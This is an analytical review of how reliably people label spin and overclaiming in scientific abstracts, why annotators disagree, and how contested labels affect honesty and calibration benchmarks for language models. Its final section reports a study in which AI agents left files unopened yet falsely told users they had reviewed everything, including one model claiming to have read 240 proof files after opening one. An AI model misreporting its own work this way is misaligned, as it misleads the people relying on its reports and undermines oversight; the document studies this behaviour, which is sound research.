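Some disagreements are about what the word "spin" should cover, and closer reading will not settle them. Koroleva and Paroubek report that some experts consider it definite spin if an abstract does not identify the primary outcome. Others call this incomplete reporting, which they regard as less serious. Koroleva and Paroubek themselves describe such omissions as either actual spin or a "spin facilitator", meaning something that makes spin harder for readers to detect.

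The omission in the cancer abstract can reasonably be called spin, because readers who don't know the primary outcome cannot tell that the treatment failed its main test. That can mislead them whatever the reason for the omission. But Koroleva and Paroubek point out that writers may leave things out because they lack space, training or clear guidelines. If every omission counts as spin, the label no longer distinguishes abstracts that push readers towards a false conclusion from those that merely fail to help them.

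This choice can greatly affect how much spin a study finds. Tier and colleagues found at least one of seven types of spin in 97% of abstracts from 160 trials of robotic devices in physiotherapy. The most common type, in 90% of abstracts, was a failure to mention adverse events such as skin irritation or falls. They count this as spin even if no adverse events occurred, because readers need to know that too. They acknowledge that the writers may not have meant to mislead.

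Someone who considers this omission incomplete reporting would arrive at a lower total for that reason alone. The published counts imply that between 81% and 88% of the abstracts, still a large majority, contained at least one of the other six types.

Because the experts disagreed, Koroleva and Paroubek dropped the word "spin" from their annotation project and planned to ask simpler questions, such as whether two phrases refer to the same outcome, or whether a sentence compares patients only with their own earlier condition. Software could combine the answers to estimate how likely an article is to contain spin, and readers would make the final decision. Koroleva and Paroubek expected annotators to disagree less on these questions, but their article describes a plan and does not test this. Even if they were right, someone would still have to decide which combinations of answers amount to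 spin.

### How often raters agree

In published studies, reviewers' agreement on spin ranges from barely above chance to fairly high. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 press releases, the trial articles behind them and 41 related news stories. Two reviewers tested their form on 15 press releases and articles, then independently looked for spin. Their mean kappa was 0.56 (range 0.43 to 0.69).

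Khan and colleagues' two reviewers agreed more often. Their kappa for whether spin was present was 0.77 in the main text's conclusions and 0.73 in the abstract's conclusions. It was lowest in the abstract's results section, at 0.64. These figures do not measure agreement on the type or level of spin.

The heart trials were probably easier to judge. Khan and colleagues included only trials with a clearly identified primary outcome and a nonsignificant result, so their reviewers knew what each conclusion should acknowledge. The 2012 study covered trials of all kinds, and about half had significant primary outcomes. In those trials, raters had to decide whether a real benefit had been exaggerated, which is harder than noticing a claimed benefit that the main test did not show. But the difference in agreement between the studies may be partly due to chance. With only 93 trials, the 95% confidence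 interval for Khan and colleagues' kappa of 0.77 runs from 0.52 to 0.91.

Tier and colleagues provide more detail, because they calculated agreement separately for each type of spin:

| Type of spin | Abstracts with it | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to mention adverse events | 90% | 95.6% | 0.78 |
| Focuses on significant outcomes other than the primary one | 30% | 83.1% | 0.60 |
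| Fails to report nonsignificant primary outcomes | 53% | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Omits primary outcomes | 49% | 75.0% | 0.48 |
| Interprets nonsignificant primary outcomes too enthusiastically | 77% | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| Recommends a treatment without a clinically important effect | 23% | 73.8% | 0.28 |
| Reports positive results and omits negative ones | 1% | 92.5% | 0.10 |

Raters agreed most about adverse events, where they mainly had to check whether the abstract mentioned any. They agreed much less about whether an interpretation was too enthusiastic or a recommendation was justified. For recommendations, the two raters initially disagreed on about 42 abstracts, more than the 36 that ended up with the label. One reason was vague wording, since raters could not agree on whether calling a device "promising" or "a treatment option" was a recommendation.

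The lowest kappa, 0.10, partly reflects how rare the label was. But the raters disagreed on 12 abstracts, and only two received the label in the end. Tier and colleagues explain that raters sometimes confused "negative" results, which favour the comparison treatment, with nonsignificant ones. The low kappa therefore also reflected a real misunderstanding, which the raw agreement of 92.5% would have hidden.

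Raters often disagreed even about whether an abstract omitted a primary outcome, partly because 27.5% of the trials never identified one. In those trials, the rules required raters to treat every outcome as primary, and some studies of walking had more than 20. Raters also had to work out whether a higher score on an unfamiliar measure was good or bad. They could therefore disagree about what a study had found before considering how the abstract described it.

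Tier and colleagues had already expanded the checklist's definitions and given raters five practice trials. They now suggest that if a trial does not name a primary outcome, raters should use the first outcome mentioned in the methods section. This would probably improve agreement, but it could excuse some misleading abstracts. If researchers measured 20 aspects of walking and only the first one improved, they could report that result alone and pass several checklist items. The current rule has the opposite fault, since few abstracts have room to report 20 outcomes. Tier and colleagues admit that they may have been too strict.

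### Kappas that do not measure agreement on spin

A review of spin can report a high kappa without showing that its raters agreed about spin. Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues (2026), in *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, found spin in 92% of the abstracts of 26 dental reviews. They report a kappa of 0.86 for deciding which articles to include, and kappas of 0.81 and 0.89 for two checklists that assess review quality. They report no kappa for spin, although two people assessed it independently.

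Galdino-Santos and colleagues tried to make one judgment less subjective. Several types of spin in the 2016 classification involve a "wide" confidence interval, and they counted an interval for an odds ratio or risk ratio as wide if its ends were more than 1.0 apart. This rule is easy to apply, but it conflicts with an example in the classification, where Yavchitz and colleagues criticize a review for concluding that albumin, a protein given to seriously ill patients, is safe. The relative risk of death was 1.11 for all patients, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.28. Those ends are only 0.33 apart, so the interval is not wide under this rule. Only the interval for patients with burns, from 0.91 to 2.78, would qualify.

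Balogun, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of "Spin" in the abstracts of systematic reviews*, report agreement on spin separately from agreement on which articles to include. They assessed 54 reviews about shoulder, arm and hand surgery, and their kappa for spin was 0.76. But this single figure covers nine types of spin, and 27 of the 28 abstracts with spin claimed a benefit despite reporting bias, which arises when unfavourable results are less likely to be published. The high kappa may therefore mostly reflect agreement between two people on that one type.

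These two reviews also define severity differently. Balogun and colleagues call spin severe when an abstract has at least two types of it. Galdino-Santos and colleagues call spin high when an abstract has even one of the nine types that experts ranked as most severe. An abstract whose only fault is an unjustified recommendation would have high spin in the dental study but not severe spin in the surgical one.

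Tier and colleagues note that earlier studies in various areas of health care found spin in 3% to 98% of abstracts. Researchers in some fields may well write more honestly than those in others, but the studies also used different checklists and raters. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) attributes some of the variation to the difficulty of telling a balanced presentation from a misleading one. Without figures for how well raters agree on spin itself, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between two fields comes from the raters.

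### Whether spin changes what readers think

Disagreements about how to label spin matter largely because spin can affect readers. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested this effect in a randomized trial with 300 clinicians. They chose published abstracts of cancer trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion. Half of the clinicians assessed an original abstract, and the other half assessed a version rewritten to remove the spin.

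Clinicians who read the original abstracts rated the treatment as more beneficial by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. These clinicians were also more interested in reading the full article, but they rated the trial as less rigorous. Perhaps some of them noticed the spin and trusted the researchers less. In an article about misreported findings, Tier and colleagues mistakenly write that spin made the methods seem more rigorous.

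Patients and caregivers seem to be more easily influenced. Boutron and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, tested news stories about drug studies. Spin raised average ratings of the treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In the trial with the largest effect, the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without it.

The 2012 study of press releases found a similar pattern among trained assessors. For each treatment, one pair read the full article and a different pair read the press release. The assessors considered 54% of the treatments beneficial based on the articles and 79% based on the press releases. Some of these differences probably arose because different people made the two judgments, but that would not explain why the press release led to a more favourable view in 19 cases and a less favourable one in only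 three.

These experiments show that spin can mislead readers, which justifies trying to identify it. They are less useful for settling disputes between raters, because the researchers deliberately chose or wrote texts with spin. Researchers could learn more by rewriting abstracts on which raters disagree, such as the one about treatment A, and testing whether readers' opinions of the treatment change. They could also compare types of spin by their measured effects instead of relying on the Cochrane members' ranking.

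### Overclaim complaints in peer review

Scientists already look for overclaims when they review each other's papers before publication. Most papers have more than one reviewer, so comparing the reviewers' complaints might show whether experts object to the same claims.

Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, studied the reviews of 64 reports submitted to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder. The funder must publish a final report on every project, so its editors can ask for changes but cannot reject a report. Reviewers or editors had raised problems that Mayo-Wilson and colleagues classed as spin in 55 reports (86%). One reviewer objected to calling an outcome "robust", and others wanted writers to admit that a significant effect was too small to matter to patients. The writers changed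 38 of these 55 reports to address the comments and gave a satisfactory reason for not changing another nine.

This shows that complaints about overclaiming are common, but it doesn't show whether reviewers agree. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues coded all the feedback on each report together, so one reviewer's objection counted the same as an objection from every reviewer. They also did not calculate how often their two assessors agreed about which comments concerned spin.

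Their comparison with journal articles provides only indirect evidence. The funder's comments about spin were relevant to 44 articles from the same projects, and 27 of these (61%) contained the same spin. The journals' reviewers may have seen nothing wrong with those claims, but they may also have objected without success or focused on other faults.

In *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark each opinion in 550 reviews of computational linguistics papers, along with any reason the reviewer gave for it. One reviewer called a paper's claim to use a "state-of-the-art" method misleading because other researchers had designed the method for different tasks. The annotators recorded that the reviewer had supported this criticism, but did not judge whether it was correct or whether another reviewer had made it too.

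Even marking opinions and reasons was difficult. In a pilot study, fourteen annotators with two hours of training reached an alpha of 0.367. Alpha rose to 0.657 when three of the researchers did the annotation themselves under revised guidelines. Comparing reviewers' complaints would first require identifying them reliably. James and colleagues, who gave reviewers' comments to language models, did not compare one reviewer with another either.

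A direct comparison would require researchers to code each review separately and match complaints to particular claims. The results would still be hard to interpret, because reviewers, unlike annotators, don't have to assess every claim. If only one of three reviewers objects to "robust", the other two may have thought the word was justified, or they may have spent their time on a more serious problem.

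## Why annotators disagree

Suppose two annotators read "Nurses who nap have better memories" and only one marks it as an overclaim. The other may have skimmed it, or the guidelines may not have specified whether a headline must mention that a difference is slight. The two may also have read the sentence differently, one as a claim about the nurses in the study and the other as a claim about nurses in general. Or they may agree exactly on how far the headline goes beyond the study but disagree about whether that is far enough to count as an overclaim.

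When two annotators disagree about whether a statement is an overclaim, one may have made a mistake, the instructions may have been unclear, or the annotators may have read the statement differently or set different thresholds for what counts as an overclaim. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the labels alone.

| Source | Typical trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator changes the label on seeing the item again |
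| Unclear instructions | Disagreements gather on cases the guidelines leave out, and shrink when someone adds a rule |
| Different reading | Annotators rank the items differently, and each can explain and repeat their own answer |
| Different threshold | Annotators rank the items alike, but one marks more of them |

Much of the research on why annotators disagree concerns natural language inference (NLI), a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is similar to checking a text for overclaims, since a claim that does not follow from its source goes beyond it. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced disagreements to uncertain sentence meanings, gaps in the guidelines and annotators' habits. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adds that clearer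 instructions can close gaps in the guidelines but do not remove ambiguity in the text itself.

A single case is often hard to assign to one source. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, a text says that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and a second sentence repeats this but adds "said the report". The original text mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators judged that the second sentence followed from it. They may have overlooked the addition, which would be a slip, or noticed it and thought it too small to matter, which would be a matter of threshold. The label is the same in either case.

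Even specialists can read the same text differently. In *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), one clinician wrote conclusions about patients and another judged whether each was definitely true, maybe true or definitely false. They agreed fairly well (kappa 0.78), and most of their disagreements were between "definitely" and "maybe", mainly because one clinician had the usual case in mind and the other made different assumptions about the patient. Annotators can also agree for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked people to explain their labels and found that, in about 13% of the data, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently.

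Some apparent disagreement comes from missing labels rather than different judgments. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator supplied a main label for only 184 of 1,677 texts, and much of that annotator's apparent disagreement with colleagues was associated with the blanks.

### The same ranking, a different threshold

In a hypothetical set of ten summaries, each goes beyond its study by a different amount, from 1 to 10 on a perfectly accurate scale. Annotator A marks every summary above 3 as an overclaim, and annotator B marks only those above 7.

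| Gap | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 to 7 | Marks | Passes |
| 8 to 10 | Marks | Marks |

A and B give the same label to six of the ten summaries. A marks 70% as overclaims and B marks 30%, so by chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.31, the highest value possible when one person marks seven of ten summaries and the other marks three. Many researchers would call that poor, but A and B see the same gaps and would put the summaries in the same order. If the guidelines had asked for the size of the gap, they would have agreed perfectly.

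Random error can produce almost the same figure. If two other annotators each mark 50 of 100 summaries and agree on 66, their kappa is 0.32. But each has marked 17 summaries that the other passed, whereas B never marks anything that A passes. Yes-or-no labels can therefore help distinguish random error from a difference in thresholds, because a pure difference in thresholds makes all the disagreements run in one direction.

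In the gene-regulation abstracts that Light and colleagues used to study hedging, one annotator marked 76 sentences as speculative and the other marked 67. If the annotators had differed only in their thresholds for calling a sentence speculative, the 76 would have included all 67, leaving nine disagreements. There were 39, so at least 30 need another explanation.

An annotator who consistently marks fewer overclaims than a colleague may have a higher threshold or may just be missing them. A lenient annotator passes small exaggerations and marks large ones, whereas a distracted annotator will sometimes miss a blatant one. To check which is happening, researchers need graded ratings as well as yes-or-no labels. Having people label some items twice also helps, because someone with a steady threshold should change their mind mainly about items close to it, while slips can occur anywhere. All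 the annotators have to judge the same items, since otherwise researchers can't distinguish a lenient annotator from one whose summaries contained fewer overclaims.

Few datasets meet these conditions, but *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes close. Four annotators labeled 500 NLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They judged their own explanations along with everyone else's, with the names removed.

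Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these judgments to estimate how much of the variation came from the items, the people who wrote the labels and the people who judged them. The judges differed widely in strictness. They estimated that an average judge would accept a typical label about 90% of the time, a judge one standard deviation stricter about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97% of the time. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict, which a simple threshold model cannot explain. All these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut rather than because they share an interpretation.

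Describing each annotator by a single threshold for overclaiming is probably too simple. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* distinguishes an annotator's general readiness to apply labels from how they separate particular neighbouring categories. An annotator judging overclaims could likewise be strict about causal verbs but lenient about claims that don't state the population studied.

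Annotators can also disagree because they set different thresholds for words like "many". One of Jiang and de Marneffe's texts describes a place, perhaps a stadium, that is "not large enough" although some forty thousand people squeezed into it. Three of five annotators thought it followed that the place "doesn't hold many people", and the other two thought the text contradicted this. A press release that calls an effect "large" or "robust" raises the same difficulty.

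### Whether every item has one correct label

If annotators differ only in their thresholds, they may still share a view of the facts. Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that every item has one correct interpretation and treat disagreement as information about the item. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a more limited case, in which plausible differences between annotators exist alongside plain errors such as lapses of attention. The argument that some items have no single correct label runs roughly as follows:

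1. Trained annotators who have the same material still give different labels.
2. The differences recur when people repeat the task.
3. Neither carelessness nor poor guidelines explains them.
4. So, for some items, more than one label is correct.

Aroyo and Welty's evidence for the claim about training comes from medical experts, who had to name the relation between two terms in a sentence and agreed on only 30% of sentences. In one sentence, patients with kidney failure who receive gadolinium agents, which doctors use in medical scans, "show signs of" the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Under the definitions, a cause is always enough to produce the disease, while a side effect is something the drug may produce. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the right answer is a matter of opinion.

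Badly drawn categories may explain some of the disagreement. Aroyo and Welty report that neither experts nor laypeople could tell when a sentence expressed one relation and not the other, so merging the two labels would have removed the disagreement without giving up the idea of a correct answer. Bad categories are a less likely explanation for the disagreement among Haber and colleagues' reviewers, who rated causal implication on a simple scale of four degrees. In a comparable NLI study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels for an item, but 83% of responses contained just one, so much of the variation lay between people who had each reached a clear verdict.

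The best evidence that differences recur comes from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They had about 50 people use a slider to rate how likely one sentence was to be true given another, for 500 pairs of sentences. They dropped unreliable raters, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They then rescaled each person's ratings so that someone who always chose high values would not seem to disagree with the others.

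Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared two models of how people rate each pair. In the first, the pair has one right answer that people miss by varying amounts, so the ratings form a single bell curve around it. The second allows several clusters of ratings. When tested on ten held-out ratings per pair, models with several clusters generally predicted better, and 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster. People split, for instance, over whether swatting something implies using force. Most pairs had a single cluster, however, so the study supports the argument for a minority of items and counts against it for the rest.

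Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether the raters disagreed because isolated sentences left them to imagine the missing details. They gave people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs to compare, and the variance of the ratings rose with the amount of text, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They call the result exploratory, and longer texts are also more tiring to read. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that annotators will agree about an overclaim once they have read the whole study.

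*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In the study, 33 graduate students judged a language model's answers in two formats, by rating each answer separately and by choosing the better of two. The same two students judged each item in both formats. If some items were inherently disputed, the pairs should have disagreed about the same ones each time. But the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and the sets of highly disputed items had an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every version of a task.

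That finding weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Two people per item give a very noisy measure of whether the item is disputed, which lowers any correlation. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from rating one. The study does show that researchers should not call a headline "ambiguous" just because annotators split over it once, under one set of instructions.

The same annotator may also answer differently on different occasions. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels the expert had designed, then repeated the work twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The episodes began in much the same places each time, but the kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, no higher than is often found between different people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators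 seem far more consistent, since they endorsed 89% of their own explained labels, but approving an explanation is easier than reaching the same answer again from scratch. One person reading myths shows little about overclaims, but if two annotators would each label a sentence differently a month later, their disagreement about it does not reflect settled views.

### How much carelessness and guidelines explain

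Carelessness explains a good deal of the disagreement. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, 188 of the 500 items (38%) had at least one label that none of the annotators who chose it still defended in the second round. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Some annotators may have simply changed their minds, though, since they had by then read their colleagues' explanations. When the researchers instead kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted, alpha was 0.69, but removing unpopular answers is bound to raise agreement.

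The items Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied still had an average of 1.5 different labels after annotators withdrew their own mistakes. This suggests that error doesn't explain all the disagreement, although the study deliberately used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Plank concedes that researchers have no settled way to tell an error from a hard case.

The claim about guidelines is the weakest part of the argument. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups and having them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

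| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement about hate speech, which is at least as contested as overclaiming, but a short definition did not help at all. Many overclaim projects give annotators little more than a definition and a few examples, so their low kappas could reflect the instructions more than the sentences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light, which leaves their result open to the same criticism.

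Guidelines do not always work this well. *TofuEval* (2024), a test of how well language models summarize dialogue, gave its annotators more training, and kappa rose from 0.1 to 0.3, which is still low. It found judgments of factual consistency relatively easy to improve, because annotators' written explanations showed where the reasoning or the instructions had gone wrong. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports disagreements that survived a pilot and revised guidelines, and argues that unclear rules cannot be the cause because its five annotators all chose different labels only about 1% of the time. This is a poor test, because even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time, and an unclear rule is more likely to split annotators between two labels than across all five.

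Aroyo and Welty accept that detailed guidelines raise agreement but deny that they improve the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so they had to mark the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital, although it naturally reads as saying she had left. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, adds that crowdworkers often give the expected answer because they can lose their pay for dissenting. Agreement that comes from fear of losing pay is not evidence that a label is correct, though neither this nor the problem with guidelines shows that the suppressed answers were right.

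Röttger and colleagues' own interpretation seems the most sensible. Detailed guidelines ask annotators to apply one view consistently, and someone has to choose that view. Once a project has fixed its yardstick and threshold, many disputed overclaims have a correct label under its rules. Before that, a summary has no correct yes-or-no label, even if everyone agrees that its gap is 5. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines cover every case, so some personal judgment remains.

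### What entitles someone to make a claim

Philosophers disagree about when a person may state something flatly, so the same sentence can be acceptable under one theory and unacceptable under another. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. A false statement always breaks this rule, however good the evidence, because nobody can know a falsehood. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey argues instead that people should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. They need not actually believe it. Her best-known example is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognizes that the evidence supports it.

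Suppose a careful randomized trial finds that naps improve nurses' memory, and the researchers write "Napping improves memory in nurses". Several larger trials later find no effect, showing that the first result was luck. Under Williamson's rule, the sentence was improper from the start, although nobody could have known that when it was written. Under Lackey's rule, it was acceptable at the time, provided that one good trial made the belief reasonable. If a press officer had repeated the sentence because of the trial while privately doubting it, Lackey's rule could allow that too, but Williamson's could not, because knowing something requires believing it.

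The standard an annotator applies also affects how readily they mark a claim as an overclaim. An annotator who expects writers to state only what they know, and who thinks a single trial never gives knowledge, will mark almost every unhedged conclusion, while one who asks only whether the belief was reasonable will accept many of them.

Experiments on which rule ordinary people apply have given conflicting answers. In *The Test of Truth* (2013), John Turri described a collector who checks her reliable inventory to see whether she owns a certain watch. The inventory lists the watch, but on this rare occasion it is wrong. Most participants said she should not tell a guest that she owns the watch, which suggests they require assertions to be true. In *The Norm of Assertion* (2018), Markus Kneer found the opposite in a series of experiments and concluded that people require only a justified belief.

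The wording of the question may explain the conflict. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann argue in *Should I Say That?* (2021) that people asked what a speaker "should" say may be thinking about what would turn out best, given facts the speaker does not have, rather than whether the speaker is entitled to say it. Their results favour a rule that does not require a statement to be true. All these experiments used everyday statements, so they do not settle what people expect of a scientific paper. But they suggest that the same annotator could give different labels when asked "Should the journalist have written this?" and "Did the evidence at the time entitle the journalist to write this?"

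### Field, expertise and audience

Knowing a subject can lead an annotator to judge a claim by whether it is true rather than whether the source supports it. In one of Aroyo and Welty's sentences, a physician was the first to identify "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts recorded that haemophilia causes the joint disease because they knew it does. Laypeople, who tended to read more literally, recorded no causal relation. An expert checking a press release may make the same mistake and accept a true causal claim even though the study showed only a correlation.

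Aroyo and Welty report that experts were no more accurate overall than the crowd, with average accuracies of 0.79 for experts and 0.81 for the crowd. On the relation "associated with", experts scored 0.31 and the crowd 0.87. Accuracy is an awkward measure here because Aroyo and Welty deny that items have one correct answer, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups understood the category differently.

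Differences between audiences are smaller where researchers have measured them directly. Scientists in Peters and colleagues' 2026 study read generics somewhat more narrowly than laypeople did. If annotators go by their own understanding, scientists will tend to accept some generics that laypeople would mark as overclaims. Guidelines rarely specify whose understanding counts, and a sentence harmless in a specialist journal may be an overclaim in a newspaper.

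The academic field of a text seems to matter less. Wührl and colleagues' annotators agreed poorly in every field, and each field had different annotators and texts, so the small differences in agreement between fields may have other causes.

An annotator's personal stake can also matter. Munir and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did, because they wanted to protect their neighbours. Parents and chemical manufacturers might similarly disagree about whether a warning on baby bottles goes too far. But group membership predicts individual labels only loosely. *Who and What?* (2026), which modelled the effects of annotators' characteristics and the texts' wording, concludes that much of the variation may come from how particular people react to particular items. Two epidemiologists with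 the same training could therefore agree on most headlines about naps but disagree about one that says "linked to".

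## What contested labels do to honesty and calibration benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, which developers use to compare language models and to check whether a new version is more honest than the last. Someone has to decide what counts as an overclaim before a benchmark can produce a score, so disagreements between annotators can affect a score that looks exact. How much this matters depends on the standard used to judge the answers and on how much of the scoring needs human judgment.

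### Beliefs, sources and confidence

MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs, has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues ask a model about the proposition three times without any pressure to lie, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. If the replies are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. Language models then translate each reply into a value, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the values. Ren and colleagues added the translation step because a model judge was unreliable when asked directly whether a statement and a belief matched.

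The translation step requires judgment. Under the rules, a reply that begins "some people say" takes no position, but one that says "all scientific evidence indicates" does. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time. That doesn't show how often two people would agree. As another check, they took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and gave it a chance to admit that it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

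*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one of MASK's six groups of prompts, the prompt supplies the facts and the model is never asked what it believes. Answers in that group are in effect checked against a source text rather than the model's beliefs, but they count towards the same honesty score as the other groups.

Faithfulness tests compare a summary with its source. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), eleven annotators marked unsupported statements, often called hallucinations, in 750 summaries by ten models. If a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless contains a hallucination, even though the statement is true. Most of the annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations. Bao and colleagues chose hard cases, taking summaries of passages on which detection software often disagreed.

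To handle borderline statements, they added two labels to the usual pair:

- **Consistent:** the passage supports the statement.
- **Benign:** the passage clearly does not support the statement, but common knowledge or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether the statement is a hallucination.
- **Unwanted:** the statement contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither supported nor true.

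Bao and colleagues found an alpha of 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted labels, 0.679 when they included benign statements as a third category, and 0.582 when they included questionable statements and merged the benign ones with the consistent ones. Annotators therefore also disagreed about which statements were open to disagreement. These figures appear to come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, so the published figures are weak evidence of whether a new group would choose the same labels.

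Scoring still requires a threshold, even with the extra labels. Bao and colleagues reduce the labels to two categories when they score detection software, counting questionable statements as hallucinations. Software can then lose points for an answer that some annotators would have given.

They also give each summary the most severe label that any annotator gave to any part of it. If each annotator wrongly marked 10% of faultless summaries, independently of the others, this rule would wrongly mark 19% of them with two annotators and 27% with three. The rule probably raises every model's measured hallucination rate, but the comparison between models is still reasonably fair because all ten summarized the same passages.

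Calibration tests compare confidence with accuracy. The tester groups answers by the confidence that the model expressed, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points. If the model gives its confidence as a number and the questions have an answer key, nobody has to judge whether an answer's wording overclaims. People do have to make judgments if the answers are open-ended, or if the model writes "likely" instead of "70%".

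Older honesty tests were less clear about their standards. TruthfulQA (2022) measures how often models repeat plausible misinformation. Ren and colleagues object that a model can improve its score by learning more facts without becoming more honest. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combined ten scenarios, ranging from admitting ignorance to giving the same answer when the prompt's capitalization changed. In one scenario, a model played a werewolf in a party game, and the benchmark counted it as lying whenever it pretended not to be one. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game as an example of behaviour that is not dishonest, because the rules permit deception.

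### Agents' reports of their own work

AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, overclaim in another way when they report work they have not done. Evaluators can check these reports against a record of the agent's actions, which is often much clearer than a scientific article. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a test made up of five file-review tasks. One task was to check 240 files of mathematical proofs, and another was to look for security problems in a billing service's code.

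A program first checked which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent (another agent to which it had delegated work). In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), at least one file went unopened. A model judge then read the report from each of those runs alongside the list of unopened files. It classified 53% of the reports as falsely claiming a complete review, 27.5% as not disclosing the gap and 20% as admitting it. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full.

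Smyth and colleagues chose a lenient threshold. An agent that saw one line of every file and claimed to have read everything would pass. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines, so a stricter threshold could have found more overclaims.

The record shows what the agent opened, but someone still has to interpret what the agent reported. Smyth and colleagues had the same judge assess each incomplete run eight times, and its verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of those runs. In most of the others, the judge's verdicts were split between an explicit overclaim and an omission. They publish no figure for agreement between people, or between people and the judge. When they chose runs to illustrate each verdict on each task, they left three combinations empty because no run was clear enough for readers to agree with the label immediately.

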